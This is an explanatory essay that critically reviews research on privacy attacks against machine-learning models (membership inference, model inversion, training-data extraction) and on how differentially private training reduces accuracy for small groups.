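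Attackers can guess that a record was in the training data if the model is very confident about it, without using shadow models. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that this is almost as accurate as the shadow-model method.

### Genetic markers from a dosing model

Pearce and Jiang write that medical models "have inadvertently revealed" patients' genetic markers. They are referring to an experiment with warfarin, a blood thinner whose proper dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) trained a model on data from 2,644 patients to predict the dose from genes, medical history and traits such as age and height. They then used the model to infer genes from the dose. Their imaginary attacker knows a patient's dose and some of the other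 facts, tries each possible version of a gene, and picks the one that best explains the dose, taking into account how common each version is.

With the model, the attacker guessed right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without it. That is a real improvement, but "revealed" is too strong a word for it, because the attacker was still wrong about roughly two patients in five. No patient lost any privacy either, because the data were already public, without names, and stood in for the private records used in similar studies.

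### Faces from a recognition system

The article shows a blurry reconstruction of a man's face beside a photograph of him. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed the face using a model that recognizes 40 people (*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*). They started from a blank image and kept adjusting its pixels to make the model more confident that the image showed a particular person. They then asked online workers to pick that person out of five photographs or answer that he was not there. For the simplest of three models, the majority answer identified the person up to 87% of the time.

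Pearce and Jiang's statement that the attack needed only the model's predictions holds for the simplest of the three models, where the attack took about a minute. For the other two, the researchers estimated that an attack using only predictions would take 50 to 80 days per face, and their published reconstructions relied on access to the models' internals. The researchers had also trained the models themselves on a standard set of photographs. Even with the simplest model, rounding the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 made the faces unrecognizable.

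### Is this a leak at all?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in 2016 to calling the warfarin result a privacy breach. As Shokri and colleagues explain his argument, the model had captured how genes affect the dose. As in the smoking example, this relationship holds for every patient, including those not in the data.

In June 2021 ten researchers, including Thomas Steinke from the article's credits, made the same argument about the census in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They were responding to the redistricting study by Kenny and colleagues, who had also predicted voters' race from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with noise in the census data as without it, which Kenny's team took as a sign of weak protection. The ten researchers argued that it showed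 the method worked as intended, because the link between names, addresses and race is a pattern in the population.

A related objection applies to the faces recovered by model inversion, which produces something like an average of a class. The average is recognizable only because each class in a face-recognition model is one person. When Shokri and colleagues tried model inversion on a model that sorts pictures into classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, they got smudges. Still, a person whose face is recovered may not care whether the image matches one of his photographs or an average of seven.

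The best reply is that some inversion attacks do work better on people in the training data. In the warfarin study, guesses were 4% more accurate for those patients than for others, and a population pattern can't explain the difference. Shokri's team answered that an attacker could measure this advantage only by already knowing the right answers. The face-recognition paper by Fredrikson and colleagues has a clearer case, in which they attacked models built from lifestyle surveys. The service hosting the models had published them along with the number of respondents behind each branch of a model's decisions. The researchers used those counts to infer sensitive answers, such as whether someone had cheated on a partner, with no false positives for people who had taken the survey. The attack was significantly less precise for everyone else.

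McSherry was right about most of the warfarin result, but the survey result is a leak by his standard. This distinction affects which remedy to choose. Private training can hide that someone took a survey, but it can't hide a link between genes and dose without damaging the dosing model. The warfarin researchers stopped their attack by adding very strong noise, but in their simulations the resulting doses increased patients' risk of dying. If the pattern is too sensitive to share, it is better to restrict who can use the model.

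### Credit card numbers in a language model

Extraction is harder to dismiss, because no population pattern predicts a stranger's credit card number. Pearce and Jiang say that language models have memorized such numbers, and they link to Carlini's 2019 post *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, which describes planting secrets in training text. For example, Carlini and his colleagues added the phrase "the random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news. Given the phrase up to "2812", the trained model completed the number. They could also recover a planted credit card number in full.

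*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the underlying paper, covers real secrets as well as planted ones. The team trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose messages a federal regulator had released. From the models, they recovered two credit card numbers and a social security number that people had typed. This justifies the article's plural, though the page it links to covers only the planted secrets.

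To measure memorization, they ranked a planted secret against every other secret of the same form, by how likely the model found each one:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possible secrets})-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so a secret at rank 1 has an exposure of about 30, and one at the middle of the list has an exposure of 1. High exposure makes a search practical. Testing every possible credit card number would take thousands of years on one graphics processor, but the team built numbers digit by digit, always extending the most likely beginnings, and needed only tens of thousands of queries. The attacker needs access to the model's probabilities and must know roughly what words surround the secret.

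These experiments also complicate the explanation in the salary example, where the model memorizes because it has hundreds of patches for 22 people. The language model memorized the planted number even though it was too small to hold a copy of its training text. The team could shrink its roughly 600,000 parameters to one byte each, or 0.6 megabytes in total, without losing the number, while the text took up 1.7 megabytes even when compressed. Overfitting was not the cause either, since memorization began in the first pass through the data and peaked while the model was still improving on new text, and standard remedies for overfitting did not prevent it.

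But the amount of data makes a large difference. Google let the team test Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on messages from millions of users. The team planted phrases in a training set of over a billion word sequences. Phrases planted only once left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 repetitions raised the exposure only to about 10, far too low for the team's search to find the phrase.

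### Testing large language models

Language models have since grown much larger, and many learn from public web pages instead of private emails. AIhub's *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number* (2021) warns that memorizing web text is also a problem, because the text contains personal details and copyrighted work.

Membership inference is difficult to measure on such models. A fair test needs training texts and other texts that differ only in whether the model saw them. If the training texts are all from before 2024 and the others are from after, an attacker can tell them apart by the events they mention. *Unpacking Multimodal Data Leakage*, a forum post about a set of experiments, reports that a classifier with no access to the model gets nearly perfect scores on most existing benchmarks. A high score on one of those benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a model leaks.

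In *Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025), the attacker knows the target's design and training setup, and trains many reference models for comparison, much as Shokri's team did with shadow models. Few real attackers could afford this for a large language model, so the results are an upper limit on what cheaper attacks could achieve in the same setting. The study also suggests that different privacy attacks may detect different signals of memorization. A developer who runs only a membership test could therefore miss text that an attacker can extract.

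Average scores are a poor guide to the danger. Shokri's best attack on the shopping model identified 99% of the members but also wrongly flagged about 7% of the non-members. With equal numbers of each, that gives the 93.5% precision in the table. But if only one candidate in a hundred was in the training data, which is closer to what a snooping neighbor would face, just 13% of the flagged records would be members. An attacker who wants to be sure about someone therefore needs a very low false positive rate.

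Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, measured attacks under this stricter condition, using smaller models trained to treat groups fairly on data about law students, bank customers and criminal defendants. They found that standard attacks underestimate the leaks, especially for sensitive subgroups. An attack that compared each person with non-members of the same subgroup detected more of the people in the training data, with no extra computing power or data.

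## How private training works and why small groups can lose accuracy

Private training limits how much a model can depend on any one example, so an attacker can learn less about that example from the model. The Google PAIR article on private training starts with two small models that separate red dots from blue ones. Their training data are identical except for one isolated dot in the upper left, which is red in one set and blue in the other. After training, the models' boundaries differ greatly near that dot, so someone with access to the model might be able to tell its color. If the color recorded how a person voted, the vote would no longer be secret. Like the lone new hire in the salary example, the dot is exposed because it has no neighbors to limit its effect on the model.

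### Clipping, noise and accounting

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a training example is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model, that shows which way and how strongly to move the parameters to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD alters these gradients before they reach the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, set out the procedure, which repeats these steps:

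1. Draw a random batch of b training examples.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer than C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to the sum, and divide by b.
5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
6. Update the running total of ε and δ.

Steps 3 and 4 together give

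$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\,z^2C^2 I)\right),$$

where z sets the amount of noise. After clipping, adding or removing one example can change the sum by at most C, and noise in proportion to C can hide a change of that size. Without clipping, a single extreme example could have a gradient so long that no fixed amount of noise would cover it.

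Pearce explains clipping and noise but leaves out the accounting that makes the method practical, so his readers can't tell how much privacy a given amount of noise provides. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's main experiment went through the data 60 times in batches of 256, or about 14,000 steps. If they had added up the ε of every step, each step's ε could have been only about 0.0004 for a total of 6.23. They used a tighter calculation, which takes into account that any one image appears in only about one batch in 234 and that the worst case rarely happens at every step.

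Their total was ε = 6.23, with δ at one in a million. That is a weak guarantee, because someone's 50% guess about one person could rise to 99.8%. The figure also slightly overstates the privacy, because they calculated it for 60,000 images but trained on 54,649. Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the setup in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* and got ε = 6.55.

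### What the digits show

Pearce measures how much private training reduces accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. His models reach 90% accuracy with 7,500 training examples only when privacy is extremely weak, but with 60,000 examples they reach it with stronger privacy than almost any real deployment offers.

However, if all ten digits are equally common, a model can reach 90% accuracy by recognizing nine of them perfectly and the tenth never. Pearce therefore looks at digits separately, and finds that detecting an "8" with high confidence takes more data or weaker privacy than detecting a "0". Private models also tend to misread a "1" that slants to the left, which is rare in the training data but no harder to read than any other "1".

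Pearce tests this in an appendix to the Google PAIR article by training simple models to tell "1" from "7", with some digits rotated 90 degrees to stand in for a small group. Models trained without rotated digits did no better on them than guessing. When 5% of the training digits were rotated, a few models learned them, but only with a lot of data and little privacy. At 10% or 20%, models with stronger privacy did well on both kinds, with no increase in the total amount of data. Pearce attributes this to diminishing returns from extra examples. The training data has more upright digits than the model needs but barely enough rotated ones, so losing the same amount of information reduces accuracy more on the rotated digits.

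The article's account of which digits are sensitive to privacy comes from Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot's *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019). They trained a series of models with increasingly strong privacy and ranked each digit by the smallest ε at which a model still classified it correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, they also required at least 90% of the less private models to classify the digit correctly.

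Some of the digits that fail first are mistakes that make a model worse, such as a "9" labeled "3". Others are legitimate but rare. Carlini and colleagues found every "1" with serifs in the training set by looking for digits that ranked low on privacy but well on their other measures. Clipping and noise suppress both kinds. The three researchers call it desirable that a private model fails on rare styles, because examples with few others like them are harder to protect, but this failure makes the model worse for people who write their "1"s with serifs.

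### Why the rare digit loses

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of "8"s in MNIST to 500 and left about 6,000 of each of the other digits. Ordinary training still reached 97% accuracy on "8" and 99% on "2". Private training reached 77% on "8" and 98% on "2".

A batch of 256 images contains two or three "8"s and about 28 examples of each common digit. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for "8" had a length of 12, while those for the common digits were below 3. Multiplying by the number of images gives a combined influence of about 28 for the "8"s and at most 84 for a common digit. The "8"s had a twelfth as many images as a common digit but at least a third as much influence, because the model made larger errors on them.

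Clipping at length 1 removes this compensation. The gradients from the "8"s can now add up to a length of at most 2 or 3, compared with 28 for a full class. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in any one direction in both cases, so the signal is at most about three times the noise for the "8"s and 35 times for a full class.

Clipping or noise alone did much less harm, with accuracy on "8" at 93% in both cases. Without clipping, the gradients for "8" were long enough to outweigh the noise. With both steps, those gradients still had an average length of 110 after 60 passes through the data, because the model was still making large errors on "8". Clipping cut each image's gradient to less than a hundredth of its original length, so each image could do little to correct those errors. Longer training weakened the privacy guarantee without closing the accuracy gap.

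Other teams found the same pattern but very different numbers. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022), Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues also made "8" about 1% of the data.

| Study | ε | Accuracy on "2", ordinary and private | Accuracy on "8", ordinary and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 6.23 | 99% and 98% | 97% and 77% |
| Xu and colleagues | 6.55 | 99% and 92% | 93% and 25% |
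| Esipova and colleagues | 5.90 | 98% and 89% | 84% and 26% |

The privacy levels are close, so most of the difference must come from the models and the training settings. The loss was 20 points in one laboratory and 68 in another, which is a reason not to treat any single figure as the accuracy lost to private training in general.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested more realistic tasks. When they trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. A model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost more accuracy on African-American English than on Standard American English. That result is weaker evidence because the private model learned too slowly, so the team simplified the task by marking 90% of the tweets with an emoji that indicated the correct answer. In a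 model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts, private training favored the most common words.

In Pearce's medical example, he reports that private training reduced the influence of Black patients' data on a model and increased that of white patients' data. This alone doesn't show that Black patients got worse predictions, because DP-SGD is designed to reduce the influence of unusual records. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on fairness, privacy and interpretability, describes more direct evidence from models that read X-rays or predict deaths, in which small groups and atypical patients lost more accuracy.

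### What the article means by "fair"

Pearce never defines fairness, but nearly all his evidence is about accuracy. The matching criterion is accuracy parity, under which a model is right equally often for every group. Many researchers prefer equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,A=0]=\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,A=1]\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

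Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. The model's only mistakes are rejecting ten applicants from the first group who would repay and approving ten from the second who wouldn't. It is 90% accurate for both groups, so accuracy parity holds, even though its mistakes only hurt applicants in the first group and only favor those in the second.

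Pearce asks whether private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Xu and colleagues use the term "equality of privacy impact" for the case where every group loses the same amount. This standard is modest because it allows an existing accuracy gap to remain. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate for one group and 80% for another, a private version that is 90% and 75% accurate meets it.

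Even by this standard, the smaller group doesn't always lose more accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict income from census data. In an American dataset with twice as many men as women, private training lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points for men and 2.8 for women. In a Dutch dataset with almost equal numbers, accuracy fell by 15.3 points for men and 4.7 for women. Both times, the group that lost more had longer gradients, which can result from small numbers or from data that is hard to fit.

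Later work on generated data found similar results. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, trained private models to generate faces and found that some common attributes deteriorated badly while some rare ones did not. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that privacy had no visible effect on one simple method of producing artificial records. Modeling each group separately generally reduced disparities, but under strong privacy it disadvantaged the minority.

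### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Some theorems appear to show that privacy and fairness conflict. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal proves that if an algorithm has a finite ε with δ = 0 and always produces an approximately fair classifier, then every classifier it produces gives everyone the same prediction.

The proof uses the fact that when δ = 0, changing one person's data can make an outcome less likely but never impossible. Changing people one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so a classifier that can result from one dataset can result from all of them. It must therefore be fair for every possible population. But suppose it rejects one kind of applicant from group 0 and accepts another kind from group 1. It would then be very unfair in a population where nearly all of group 0 are of the first kind and would repay, and nearly all of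 group 1 are of the second kind and would default.

This rules out guaranteed fairness, which is much more than a lender needs. At ε = 1, changing 1,000 people's data can reduce a classifier's probability by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the theorem, an unfair result that unlikely is still a failure, though nobody would ever see it. *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) had already argued that privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates, but it also described a private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability. Agarwal found a gap in the paper's proof of the negative result, and his theorem is meant to repair it.

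Ferry and colleagues write that the impossibility extends to a small positive δ. Agarwal's argument doesn't directly apply to that case, because an outcome with a probability below δ can become impossible after one change to the data. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms designed to provide both differential privacy and equalized odds, and Agarwal notes that they rely on a positive δ.

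Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) prove in *How unfair is private learning?* that if the data contain many rare types, a private algorithm can't be accurate overall and also do well on minorities. This result is closer to Pearce's concern. Accepting lower overall accuracy can make the algorithm fair, even under strict privacy.

How much private training reduces accuracy depends on the task. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* reproduces an experiment on the American income data at ε = 0.1, which is very strong privacy. An ordinary neural network was 84.1% accurate, with a gap of 0.131 between the rates at which it made favorable predictions for two groups. The private network was 84.0% accurate, with a gap of 0.136. These changes are well within the variation between runs. Adding a penalty for unfairness reduced the gap to 0.048 and accuracy to 83.0%. The results show almost no effect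 of privacy on fairness, although the paper presents them as evidence that privacy makes models less fair.

### Changing the training method

To even out accuracy, Xu and colleagues give each group its own clipping limit, with a higher one for groups whose gradients are often too long. In Esipova and colleagues' tests, this raised the privately trained model's accuracy on the rare "8" from 26% to 59%. The method requires a group label for every training example. It also makes privacy uneven, because the noise has to match the highest limit, which gives groups with lower limits more protection than they need.

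Esipova and colleagues traced most of the harm to a change in the direction of the summed gradients. Clipping shortens long gradients most, which turns the sum away from the groups that the model serves worst. Shortening all gradients in the same proportion would preserve the sum's direction. In a test without noise, accuracy on "8" was 93.5% when clipping changed only the length of the sum and 84.1% when it changed only the direction. Their method multiplies nearly all gradients by the same factor and needs no group labels. It reached 65.5% on "8" and also improved accuracy on "2", though accuracy on "8" remained 19 points lower than with ordinary training.

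Developers can also adjust the clipping limit during training. This can backfire, because the gradients of well-learned examples shrink, and if the limit shrinks with them, the gradients of rare examples are clipped even more. Bounded adaptive clipping prevents this by setting a minimum for the limit.

Pearce recommends PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) as an alternative to DP-SGD. A developer divides the private data among many "teacher" models, which vote on how to label public examples. The developer adds noise to the votes and trains a "student" model on the resulting labels. In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) found that PATE was at least about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on "8"s when they were rare in MNIST. On photographs of house numbers, where the researchers had only halved the number of "8"s, each method got fewer than 5% of them right.

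PATE can lose accuracy on small groups too. Dividing 500 "8"s among 50 teachers leaves ten for each. With 250 teachers, each had only two, and accuracy on "8" fell almost to zero. PATE also needs public examples, which a hospital may not have.

Later research has been less encouraging about his hope for better dataset cleaning. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a filter on digits in which color marks a minority within each class. The filter removed minority examples more often and reduced accuracy for them, most of all when they were very rare. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) describes a similar dilemma. Training methods that resist malicious data often produce unfair models, but without that resistance an attacker can make a model unfair.

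### Starting from a pre-trained model

The most encouraging results come from models pretrained on public data and then trained on private data only in the last stage. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports that private medical classifiers trained this way had accuracy gaps between demographic groups no larger than those of non-private classifiers. Pretraining gives a model most of the visual features it needs, so it has less to learn from a few examples whose gradients are clipped and mixed with noise.

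Part of the improvement may come from choosing training settings for private training instead of copying them from an ordinary model. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) found that this reduces disparities in some cases but not in general. It also found that a gap on one measure of performance may not appear on another. Trying many settings on private data also reduces privacy, so the stated privacy guarantee is accurate only if the developer counts those runs.

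Private training in the last stage doesn't protect people whose personal details appear in the public data. Google avoided this problem with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025 and trained privately from the start, with ε at most 2. The guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so a fact that appears in many passages gets less protection. Google likened the model's abilities to those of non-private models from about five years earlier. Average scores can't show whether the model works as well for speakers of less common dialects as for everyone else.

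### Collecting more data from small groups

Pearce's main advice is to collect more data from underrepresented groups, which is sound when a group's problem is its small size. Noise in DP-SGD doesn't grow with the amount of data, so every additional "8" in a batch strengthens the signal. Looking for the missing examples is also far more efficient than enlarging the whole dataset. Doubling the 500 "8"s takes 500 new images if the collector looks only for "8"s, and about 55,000 if they take digits as they come.

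Pearce explains in a footnote that rebalancing the digits is not an easy fix. Using each "8" twelve times would match the count of the other digits, but it would give each of those images up to twelve times the influence and weaken its privacy protection accordingly. Cutting every digit to 500 images would leave 5,000 in total, and his models struggled to reach 90% accuracy even with 7,500.

More data can't remove the error that clipping introduces. If a group's gradients have a length of 10 and the limit is 1, the average of a million clipped gradients still has a length of at most 1. The Dutch men lost three times as much accuracy as the women even though the two groups were almost the same size, so balancing the group sizes would not have helped the men. A different clipping method is the better remedy for such a group.

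Collecting more data from a small group also puts more of the people it is supposed to help at risk of membership inference. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites several studies in which underrepresented groups were more vulnerable to these attacks. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) proposes including such burdens in the definition of fairness, by considering whether each group's privacy budget is equitable given the burden privacy places on that group. Some groups can't supply much more data in any case, such as patients with a disease that only 500 people have.
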